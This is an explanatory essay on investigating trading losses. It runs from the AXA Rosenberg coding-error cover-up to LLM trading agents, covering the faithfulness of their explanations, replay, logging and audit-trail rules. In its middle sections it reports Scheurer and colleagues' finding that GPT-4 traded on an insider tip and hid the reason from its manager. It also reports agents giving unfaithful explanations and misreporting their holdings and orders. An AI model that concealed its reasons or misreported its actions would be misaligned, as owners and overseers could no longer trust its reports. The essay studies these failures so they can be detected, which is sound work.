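In April 2007, two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimizer. Some of the risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale. For example, if an optimizer is set up for percentages and receives 0.05 instead of 5, it treats the risk as a hundredth of its true size. The optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to the risks that many shares had in common. The simulations the firm ran before using the new version did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the programmers' work.

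An employee found the error in June 2009, while comparing the model with a newer version, and wanted to correct it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it in place for the time being, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011).

Clients were already complaining about poor returns and about holding too much in certain industries. In July 2009 the firm told one client that market volatility was to blame. In October a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in November, after staff had corrected it. The firm told its clients about the error on 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at its offices. In its letter, it admitted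 that it had not reported the matter in a "complete and timely manner", according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*.

### Why volatility was a believable excuse

The error remained in the model throughout the worst of the global financial crisis, when most investors were losing money, and this made it harder to detect. Suppose a sound model would put 10 percent of a portfolio in bank shares, the faulty one puts in 30 percent, and all other shares keep their price.

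| | Calm month: bank shares fall 2% | Crash: bank shares fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 10% in banks | 0.2% | 4% |
| Loss with 30% in banks | 0.6% | 12% |
| Extra loss from the error | 0.4 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

The client would hardly notice the extra loss in the calm month. In the crash it is large, but other investors also have large losses, so volatility sounds like a complete explanation. It is partly true, since the client would have lost nothing if bank shares had not fallen. AXA Rosenberg's excuse was misleading for the same reason. According to the SEC, the error was responsible for the poor returns "in part", but the firm mentioned only volatility.

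A comparison with a corrected model shows that blaming the market is an excuse, because both models trade in the same market. In the example, the corrected portfolio loses 4 percent in the crash, so the fall in bank shares cannot explain why the client lost 12 percent. The employee who found the real error had noticed a similar difference between two versions of the model.

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm hired by AXA Rosenberg, used a similar comparison to estimate what clients had lost. For each month and affected account, it estimated how much extra exposure to the shared risks the error might have caused and how that exposure had changed the return. It assumed that any money saved would have stayed invested. The estimated losses totaled $216,806,864 across 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 client portfolios, an average of about $357,000 each. The total can only be an estimate because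 the portfolios that a working model would have chosen never existed.

A Shapley split would have undercompensated these clients. In the bank example, it assigns 8 points of the 12-point loss to the market and only 4 to the error, because the error adds nothing to the loss if we introduce it before bank shares fall. A firm that paid only the error's share would return half of what its mistake had cost, and the client could not recover the rest from the market. The but-for test assigns 8 points to the error, which is the amount the firm would have to pay to put the client where a working model would have left them.

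AXA Rosenberg's clients got back the whole estimated loss. According to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*, the cases were the agency's first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The penalties totaled $27.5 million, including $2.5 million paid by Rosenberg himself, whom the SEC also barred from the industry.

Comparing a model with a corrected version works best when the firm's own trades hardly move prices, because both versions would then have faced nearly the same market. Such a comparison would not have settled the argument over the flash crash, because removing the large order would have changed the prices that everyone else was reacting to. The comparison is also harder with an LLM agent, which may give a different answer each time it runs.

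Clients can't usually make the comparison themselves. At AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and a small group around him had full access to the model's code. But clients can examine a portfolio's holdings as well as its losses. Volatility can explain a loss on bank shares, but not why a portfolio that should have 10 percent in banks has 30 percent. A fall in bank share prices would tend to reduce that percentage.

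## Can the agent's own explanation be trusted?

AXA Rosenberg's model gave no reasons for its trades, whereas an LLM agent can explain every trade in plain English. But the agent's explanation can be clear and sensible and still have little to do with why it traded, so it may not give an investigator the real reason.

### Where the reasons come from

An LLM writes a small piece of text at a time, often a single word, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the owner's instructions, the market data and what the model has already written. The model writes both its reasons and its trading orders this way, so it matters which it writes first.

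Suppose an agent writes "The report of an investigation makes this share too risky" and then an order to sell 300 shares. The model's input already included that sentence when the model produced the order, so the sentence could have influenced the order. But the price data alone might have led to the same sale. If the agent writes the order first, the sentence cannot have caused it, and the model is writing a reason to fit an order it has already given.

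An agent that works in several steps may also write notes as it goes, such as its reason for checking the news before selling. An owner can also ask for an explanation long after the sale, when the model has only what the agent software stored about it. The model then has to infer a likely reason from that record, as anyone else would. The provider may even have replaced the model by then.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that LLMs' explanations are often highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model has no access to information about how it reached its decision, and its developers train it to write coherent, helpful text. The paper also cites studies in which people found LLMs' explanations persuasive even when the answers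 were wrong. An owner who spends ten seconds on each approval is unlikely to judge explanations better than the people in those studies.

### How to test an explanation

To test an explanation, an investigator changes one input and runs the decision again. The decision should usually change if the agent called that input decisive, and stay the same if the agent left it out of its explanation.

In an invented example, an agent sold 300 shares after seeing a 4 percent fall in the price and a report of an investigation. It explained that it sold because of the report. An investigator then ran the decision 20 times with each combination of these inputs.

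| What the agent sees | Runs in which it sells |
|---|---|
| Report and price fall | 18 of 20 |
| Price fall only | 17 of 20 |
| Report only | 3 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

The agent's explanation is unfaithful. Removing the report hardly changes anything, but removing the price fall, which the agent never mentioned, stops most of the sales.

The repeated runs are necessary because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an agent sells 60 percent of the time whether or not it sees the report. If an investigator reruns one of its sales only once, without the report, there is a 40 percent chance that the agent will keep the shares. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the report had caused the sale.

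Inputs also need to be removed together. If the report and the price fall were each enough to make the agent sell, removing only one would change nothing, and both would look irrelevant. The but-for test has the same weakness when two accounts post the same false headline.

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider tests of this kind unreliable for LLMs. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, even though the meaning stays the same. A model may also ignore the input and answer from memory, as Gemini seems to have done when it recognised the hoax tweet from 2013. The tests are still useful if they are designed carefully. An investigator can make edits that don't affect the meaning, such as removing a comma, and count how often they change the decision. If removing the report changes the decision far more often, the report's content probably influences it.

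Hansen and Lee's experiment with swapped colours tested an input that an explanation might easily leave out. The new colours changed many of the agents' decisions, so any explanation that did not mention colour would have been incomplete.

### The trader that hid its tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested whether an LLM would conceal the reason for a trade. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager in a simulated firm, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to lie. How often it did so depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading.

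*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes the usual interpretation of this result. It argues that GPT-4 may simply have continued the story it was given, in which a cover-up was a natural next step, and that the experiment does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

This objection matters little to an owner who receives such a report, because the report is misleading whether or not the agent meant to mislead. But it does affect how widely the result applies. If the dramatic setting produced the lie, an agent that rebalances a pension may rarely do anything similar.

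GPT-4 is also several generations old, and researchers have had to change how they test newer models. A common older method was to put a hint, such as a suggested answer, into a question and check whether the model admitted using it. Newer models follow such hints less often, so the method reveals less about them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful.

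### Explanations that help to predict

Mayne and colleagues therefore measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. For example, if an agent says it sold because of a report and the explanation is faithful, the agent should be less likely to sell without one. This measure does not require catching the model in a false explanation.

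They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. Five LLMs acted as observers and predicted the model's answer to a similar case, which usually differed in one or two details. They made each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

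(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that the explanation delivers. If observers are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 79 percent with one, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30 percent.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped an observer predict its answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the explanations scored between 11 and 37 percent. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for only part of the gap between these scores and 100 percent. For one model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 91 percent, but its explanations scored 35 percent.

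A helpful explanation could still be a good guess rather than a report of what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
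| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. But the advantage is small, since about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply without access to the decision.

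Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one question, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its explanation had left out the detail that changed its decision, the sex of the victims.

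If the same rate held for trading, an agent that explained 60 orders an hour would give four or five such reasons every hour. The rate may not hold, because the experiment used short descriptions with a fixed list of details. Scores also varied by task, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and they leave open how their results relate to cases where a model might hide its reasons, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

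### Harder decisions, worse explanations

A crash is more complicated than a list of symptoms, since the agent has to respond to other traders while prices keep changing. Like trading in a crash, poker involves hidden information, opponents and money at stake. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs play poker against one another and against simple programs. The models had to explain each move before making it.

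A second LLM then compared each explanation with the move and with facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning. It labelled explanations "rationalised" if they contradicted those facts, gave an implausible reason or left out something relevant. A separate program applied fixed rules to the same 2,427 decisions.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the LLM | Rationalised, according to the rules |
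|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After the fifth | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The LLM also labelled 77 percent of explanations for high-risk moves as rationalised, compared with 38 percent for low-risk ones. If trading is similar, an agent's explanations are less reliable for high-risk trades, which investigators most need to understand.

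These figures have several limitations. Wang and colleagues describe them as a measure of faithfulness, but the comparison does not show what caused the move. A weak player who honestly explains a bad idea could get the same label as one who invents a reason afterwards, and there are more ways to play badly later in a hand. The fixed rules labelled all 278 high-risk moves as rationalised, which suggests that they may have counted the risk itself against the explanation. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, and they dated from 2025.

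In another part of the study, the researchers did change an input. Each model kept a profile of its opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. When the researchers altered one score, the model changed its move about a quarter of the time, usually in the expected direction. The profiles therefore influenced the models' play, even though the models' explanations were often poor.

The closest evidence from trading is more limited. Wang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that LLMs' explanations often did not match their trades in Alpha Arena, a contest in which the models traded in live cryptocurrency and stock markets.

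### Asking for a reason can change the choice

Requiring an agent to explain a decision can change that decision, because the request becomes part of the text the model reads.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested this with 20 models and three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the model could take $3,500 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $5,000. The gamble pays $4,000 on average, so a trader who cares only about the average payoff should take it. In another version, the same amounts were losses. The researchers asked for the choice alone, the choice with one sentence of explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation, and repeated each question ten times.

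The effect depended on the kind of model. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly made the same choices whatever explanation the researchers requested. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, changed more. Asking them for a one-sentence explanation usually moved their choices closer to those with the best average payoff, while asking for a mathematical one often moved them partly back. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as either request moved its choices further away.

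Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order of the model's choice and explanation mattered. If a model gives its choice first, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice, but the request for an explanation still could have. Three pairs of gambles are also a narrow basis for conclusions about trading.

Still, the result is a good reason to test an agent in exactly the form in which it will trade. If a firm tests an agent that produces only orders, then asks it to give reasons as well to satisfy auditors, the firm is running an agent whose choices it has not tested. Similarly, if an investigator reruns an old decision and adds "and explain why" to the original prompt, the agent could make a different trade. It is safer to rerun the decision with the prompt unchanged and ask for the explanation separately.

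### What LiveTradeBench's agents mentioned

Counts of trading agents' explanations can be misleading, though the explanations are easy to collect and count. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 LLMs simulated accounts and let them trade on live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The agents chose among 15 US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Each day they received recent prices, news summaries and their own past holdings.

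Another LLM read each day's reasoning and recorded which of these inputs it mentioned. News came up most often, followed by prices and then the agent's holdings. This count doesn't establish that the agents traded mainly on news, because it covers only what they wrote about, and nobody tested whether their trades would change without the news.

In late August, the average share of cash in the stock accounts fell from 17 to 7.5 percent within four trading days. GPT-4.1 explained its purchases of technology shares by citing "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment". But those shares had also been rising, and GPT-4.1 had access to their recent prices, so the news, the rising prices or both could have led it to buy. To find out which, a researcher could give it the same prices without the news, and then the same news with flat prices.

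News may also come up often because it is easy to write about. A sentence about strong earnings makes a better explanation than "the price went up yesterday". The instructions also encouraged this, because they called for a short explanation of why the agent's allocation would improve its returns. An agent could follow them fully by justifying its allocation, without revealing what had influenced its choice.

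In the one test that changed something other than the wording, Yu and colleagues calculated what the agents would have earned if each decision had taken effect some days later. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced returns by about 2 percent. In the stock market, a two-day delay made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the agents were not guessing at random. The Polymarket result supports this, but it does not show whether the useful information came from news or prices.

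### Don't human traders do the same?

People also give reasons that did not produce their decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling more than we can know*, as evidence that a person's coherent account of their own behaviour may have little to do with its real causes. Ge and colleagues cite research showing that putting reasons into words can change people's judgements too. People can also lie, as AXA Rosenberg did when it blamed volatility for losses that its own error had helped to cause.

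Human traders also rationalise their decisions, so it would be unfair to reject LLM agents simply because their explanations can be wrong. But that does not make the agents' explanations more reliable, and a firm should check them as it should check its traders' explanations.

An LLM's explanations are also much easier to test than a person's. An investigator with the original model and inputs can rerun the LLM's decision a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, but nobody can make a trader forget the outcome and decide again. However, a trader may remember a phone call that nobody recorded, and can face dismissal or prosecution for lying about it. An LLM has no memory of the decision outside the stored text, and no penalty gives it the same reason to be honest.

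### What an explanation is good for

An investigator can treat an explanation as a hypothesis. When Claude 3.7 sold at 62 in Hansen and Lee's experiment, it gave a calculation that used only its private signal and left out what other traders had done. An investigator can test this explanation by keeping the signal and the price the same, changing the earlier trades, and seeing whether the decision changes. Without the explanation, an investigator might have taken much longer to think of checking the effect of the earlier trades.

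An explanation can also record the agent's stated intent, if the agent software saves it before sending the order. Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve "a small purchase to spread the risk", but the order would spend the whole account on one share. Anyone can see the mismatch without knowing what happened inside the model. The saved text also shows what the owner had been told when they approved the order, which matters for deciding whether it is fair to hold them accountable for it.

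Some claims in an agent's explanation can be checked whether or not they influenced its decision. If an agent recommends selling because the SEC has opened an investigation, its owner can check whether there is one. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating explanations as arguments for a person to examine. They add that explanations alone are not enough when an agent makes high-stakes decisions autonomously, since nobody might examine the argument until after the money is lost.

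An agent's explanation cannot prove that the stated reason caused the trade, or that it was the only cause. Checking the explanation against the agent's logs can show, for example, that the agent received a report before it sold shares, but not that it would have kept them without the report.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only the agent's own decision. In the earlier example of a $2,400 loss, the agent could truthfully explain that it sold because of the headline and its rule. But it could not have determined that the same sale would have cost only $30 if other agents had not been selling too.

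## What records let an investigator reconstruct a decision?

Checking an agent's explanation requires a record of what the agent saw and did. A brokerage statement lists the share, price and time of a trade, but not the news the agent had read or the instructions it was following. Often nobody can recover that information later unless the agent software saved it.

### What to keep for one trade

| Record | Question it answers |
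|---|---|
| The owner's instructions, with the time of every edit | What was the agent supposed to do at that moment? |
| The model's name, version and settings | Which system made the decision, and can anyone run it again? |
| Prices and news exactly as the agent received them | What could the agent have known? |
| Notes carried over from earlier decisions | Did an old mistake influence this decision? |
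| Every tool call, with its inputs and results | What did the agent look up, and what did it find? |
| The model's full output, including the proposed order | What did the agent try to do, and what reason did it give? |
| Each limit check and its result | Did code change the order, block it or let it through? |
| Any human approval, with what the screen showed and for how long | Did a person have a fair chance to refuse? |
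| Broker messages and completed trades | What happened in the market? |

The software should save the text of each news item instead of a link, because publishers correct and delete stories. It should also record the settings it actually sent to the model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes tests in which the logs gave Claude's temperature as zero, although the software had never sent that setting. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.)

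Xia and colleagues warn that the summaries an agent stores of its old trades can include details that never happened. They want every summary to keep a pointer to the original log. False notes can also change later decisions. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) gave models false reports of their own risk violations, which could make them too cautious. An investigator who had only the true trading history could not explain that caution.

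All the timestamps have to come from synchronised clocks. Suppose a false report appears at 10:02:05 and an agent sells at 10:02:07, but the agent's clock is three seconds slow. The log then shows the sale at 10:02:04, before the report, so the report seems not to have caused it.

These records are usually spread across several companies. The agent software has the tool calls, the model provider has a record of which model version ran, and the broker has the completed trades. An investigator can link these records if the same order number appears in each company's set.

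### Investigating one sale

In an invented example, an agent holds 300 shares for an owner who has told it to "always keep at least 100 shares". On Monday evening, the owner adds "unless there is serious bad news". Tuesday's records show this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The agent receives the order book, with a best bid of $100.00 and a best offer of $100.02 |
| 10:02:07 | A news search returns one unsourced report that regulators are investigating the company |
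| 10:02:31 | The model proposes to sell all 300 shares, because "several outlets report an investigation and buyers are disappearing" |
| 10:02:32 | The order passes the only limit, a cap of $50,000 per order |
| 10:02:34 | The shares sell at an average of $92 |
| 10:20:00 | The company denies the report, and the price returns to $100 |

The timeline rules out anything the agent learned after 10:02:31, such as the denial. It does not establish that the report caused the sale.

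The investigator next compares the order with the instructions. The sale would have broken Sunday's version. Whether it broke Monday's version depends on whether an unsourced report counts as serious bad news, and no log can show what the owner meant by that phrase.

The agent's stated reasons do not match the data. Its search returned one report, not several, and the order book it had received showed plenty of buyers close to $100. An investigator can establish this in minutes, but not whether those reasons influenced the decision.

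The investigator then reruns the decision many times with the same inputs. If the agent sells everything in 14 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. If it does so in 140 of 200 runs, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. In that case the sale was typical of this agent, though repeated runs can't explain why the original run ended in a sale.

The investigator then changes one input at a time. Suppose the agent sells in only 4 of 200 runs without the report, and that with the report and Sunday's instructions it usually sells 200 shares and never all 300. Then both the report and the owner's edit influenced the decision, at least when the agent runs on these inputs.

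The last step is to estimate the effect on price. The bids in the saved order book would have bought all 300 shares at an average of $99.90, which would have cost the owner $30. The owner lost $2,400, so most of the loss arose because bids disappeared, or other sellers used them up, in the 29 seconds before the sale. If selling 100 fewer shares would not have changed the price, the owner's edit cost $800, but that assumption is a guess about how other traders would have behaved. Xia and colleagues recommend labelling such estimates as hypothetical, so that nobody mistakes them for facts from the log.

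### Why the same agent gives different answers

The investigation above assumes that the investigator can still run the same agent under the same conditions. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested how consistent LLMs' outputs are across repeated runs of financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. They ran five models 16 times under each condition. At temperature zero, which should remove randomness, two small models produced identical text every time. For GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, only 12.5 percent of the outputs were identical.

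Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work. Five models are weak evidence for a general rule about size, and the test counted any change of wording as a difference, even if the answer stayed the same. But the variation itself is well documented. They cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The lab traced this mainly to batching, in which a provider's computers process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch can slightly change the model's calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

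For trading, it matters more whether the decision changes. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer models on 100 invented cases, running each case three times. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data, so none involved trading. The table leaves out the few cases with invalid records.

| Average share of runs that matched the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
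|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Which tools the model used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33 percent, because at least one run always matches the most common result. The bottom row is not far above that. The models usually reached the same decision, but often through different steps. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a data problem. One run worded its search in a way that found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases, yet all three made the same decision. An investigator who reruns an agent and gets the same trade may therefore not have reproduced the steps that led to it.

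The number of runs also affects how repeatable an agent appears. If an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight, so a vendor could make its agent look more consistent by testing it fewer times.

An investigator also has to choose between a live rerun and a frozen replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a news search for the invented sale would now also return the company's denial. In a frozen replay, the agent gets the saved results, which is closer to the original conditions. But if the agent words its search differently this time, there is no saved result for that search. Khatchadourian says an investigator needs a rule for such calls, and any rule adds an assumption to the replay.

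The original model may also be gone. Providers retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two, and a dispute over a loss can last longer. Even a model with the same name may have changed. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) requested ten models by name through an online gateway and recorded the names returned. Requests for DeepSeek and Claude each returned more than one name, and even a matching name would not have proved that the model was unchanged.

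An owner can avoid some of these problems by running a small open model on their own computer and keeping a copy of it. In Khatchadourian's earlier tests, one such model made the same decision in all eight runs of each of 50 compliance cases, using the same tools in the same order. A repeatable model can still be wrong, because it may overlook the same fact every time. Whichever model the owner chooses, an investigator cannot rerun the market without the agent's order.

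### Logs with missing or false entries

A log can be badly incomplete without looking unusual. In September 2026 Khatchadourian had two small models work through eight simple accounting cases, three times each, and every repeat matched. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from one copy of each of the 48 logs and every call from another. The damaged logs still matched perfectly across repeats, because they were missing the same entries.

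One check tested whether each log contained the tools that the case required. It caught only half of the damaged copies, because the other half came from cases that required no tools. A second check compared each log with a separate list kept by the program that ran the tools, and it caught all of the damaged copies. An investigator therefore needs two independent records of an agent's actions, which are more useful than many copies of one record.

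Logs can also contain decisions that were never made. When the software in Khatchadourian's earlier tests could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default one. The logs did not mark the defaults, so nobody can now separate them from the models' real choices. In trading, a default of "hold" could make a program that had crashed appear to have chosen to keep its positions.

An agent's own account of what it did is an even weaker record. Tian and colleagues, of the company DGrid AI, gave ten models a simulated $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies at real prices. After each round, the model received a receipt and had to report its cash, its holdings and the number of completed orders. About 91 percent of the reports were correct. Only 14 percent of the DeepSeek model's reports were correct, although almost 99 percent of its trading decisions were in the right form.

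The checking program could not read more than half of the failed reports. Others were wrong. One gave the number of orders that had gone through as two when the agent had placed none, and another gave it as 1,584,655,368. But when Tian and colleagues recalculated each account from the recorded trades, the cash and holdings matched every time. An investigator should use the broker's messages, not the agent's summary, to find out what an agent bought or sold.

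### Tying the story to the log

To stop an LLM from inventing a strategic reason for a random failure, Xia and colleagues propose that every account of a trade cite the order number and a hash of the market data the agent used. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the agent's stated reason for waiting is a wide gap between the best bid and offer, an auditor can look up the data, confirm that the hash matches, and measure the gap.

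This would have exposed both false reasons in the invented sale. But it works only for claims about recorded facts, and Xia and colleagues have not tested it.

Xue's TradeArena, a simulated market for testing trading agents, saves what the agent observed, its signals and decisions, the risk checks, the orders, the completed trades, the portfolio and the agent's memory. A program then flags reasons that the record does not support, such as when an agent cites earnings news that was not in its prompt or claims to have had no earlier problems when its memory lists several. Xue treats these flags as a rough measure. A flagged reason may still be true, because the model may correctly remember something from its training that was not in the prompt.

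Saving each stage separately also helps show how much of a result came from the decision and how much from its execution. Xue tested a rule-based agent on five years of prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. It gained 97 percent when the simulation carried out orders almost perfectly, but only 14 percent with realistic costs, delays and rejected orders. An investigator with only the final balance might have blamed the rule for returns lost in execution. In another test, an LLM gave reasons for buying shares that tended to rise and fall together, and the risk checks cut those positions. The completed trades alone would not have shown what the LLM had proposed.

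Some agents used outside the laboratory keep similar records. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), Raven-Agent, which trades on prediction markets, records which markets it scanned, which it rejected, its probability estimates and the reason for each proposed trade. It records these as it works, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on an explanation written after the result was known.

### Which step went wrong?

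Many trading systems divide the work among several LLM agents, such as a news analyst, a trader and a risk manager. A complete log of their conversation can be long, so it would help if another LLM could read it and find the mistake.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering general questions that required web searches and similar work, not trading. The researchers defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts labelled the failures, and LLMs then tried to match the labels.

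The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. No method exceeded 9 percent at finding the step for the most carefully designed system in the set. These scores come from models available in early 2025, so today's models may do better. The experts who labeled the failures were also unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they could not rerun each task to see whether a correction would have worked.

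The definition applies a but-for test to single steps, which would cause problems in trading. Suppose the analyst accepts a false report and the risk manager approves the sale without checking it. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss, so both are decisive errors, but choosing the earliest puts the blame on the analyst. A firm that wants to prevent the next loss may learn more from the risk manager's mistake, because catching errors was that agent's job. The definition also treats failure as all or nothing, whereas a trading mistake may only make a loss larger.

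### What the rules require

Investigators of the 2010 flash crash had to piece together records from many separate systems. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in US shares and options. Brokers report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, along with a code for the customer. They must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. That accuracy is ample for an LLM agent that takes 20 seconds to decide, but Knight Capital's router would have made about 75 trades in 50 milliseconds.

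The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does not cover futures, so it would not include the E-mini order at the centre of the official account of the flash crash.

The EU's clock rules, as first adopted under its MiFID II trading law, allow clocks to be off by 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other automated trading, and one second for trades that people arrange by voice. High-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years. RTS 6 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to record each important change to their software, including who made it and who approved it. A change to an LLM agent's prompt can matter as much as a change to its code, so a sensible firm would record both the same way.

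FINRA's 2026 oversight report comes closest to dealing with LLM agents directly. It suggests that brokers using generative AI store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's reasoning over many steps can be hard to trace. The report describes good practice and creates no new legal duties.

An investigator can learn from the order records in these systems what someone traded, but not why. In the CAT, the invented sale would appear as an order for 300 shares with a customer code, precise times and a price. It could look the same as an order the owner had typed by hand. The record would not show the false report, Monday's edit or the model's reasons, even if it included an algorithm identifier like India's. An EU firm must name the person or algorithm that made an investment decision inside the firm, but this does not cover a customer's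 own agent, which makes its decisions outside the firm.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

An LLM agent's text takes little storage space. In Tian and colleagues' study, agents trading through ten cryptocurrency accounts made decisions about every 15 minutes for eight days and used about 211 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At roughly four characters per token, that is less than a gigabyte. Detailed order books take much more space, but an owner can save just the part the agent saw.

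Replays are also affordable for a loss of any size. The average request in that study used about 14,300 tokens. At that rate, the three sets of 200 runs in the invented investigation would use 8.6 million tokens, which would cost $43 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Expert time costs more. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. None of those failures involved a market.

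Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping everything. An owner may tell an agent about a divorce, an illness or a plan to buy a house, and a full log stores this along with the account balance. Even the much simpler CAT has raised privacy concerns, and in 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to it. An agent's log may also contain passwords or access keys, which the software should remove before saving.

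Firms also have reasons for secrecy, because someone who reads an agent's instructions can predict its orders and trade ahead of them. Model providers guard their systems, and some show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Researchers withhold some material too. Xue published tables of results and redacted lists of the stored requests, but not the models' original text, and *Beyond Forecasting* leaves out private credentials. These precautions are reasonable, but without the original text, outsiders cannot fully check Xue's work.

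A firm can keep its log private and still make it hard to alter undetected. Each evening, it could send a regulator or an exchange a hash of that day's log. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. If a dispute arises, the firm hands over the log, and the investigator checks that its hash matches the one the firm sent. If the firm held the only copy of the hash, it could hide a mistake by changing the log and the hash together.

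However, a hash cannot reveal what the firm left out before calculating it. To find missing entries, the investigator needs a separate record kept by someone else, like the list that exposed Khatchadourian's deleted tool calls. A retail agent's broker can keep much of that record, because it receives every quote request and order sent through its connection. The agent's news searches often bypass the broker, so the owner may have the only copy of the false report that set off the sale.
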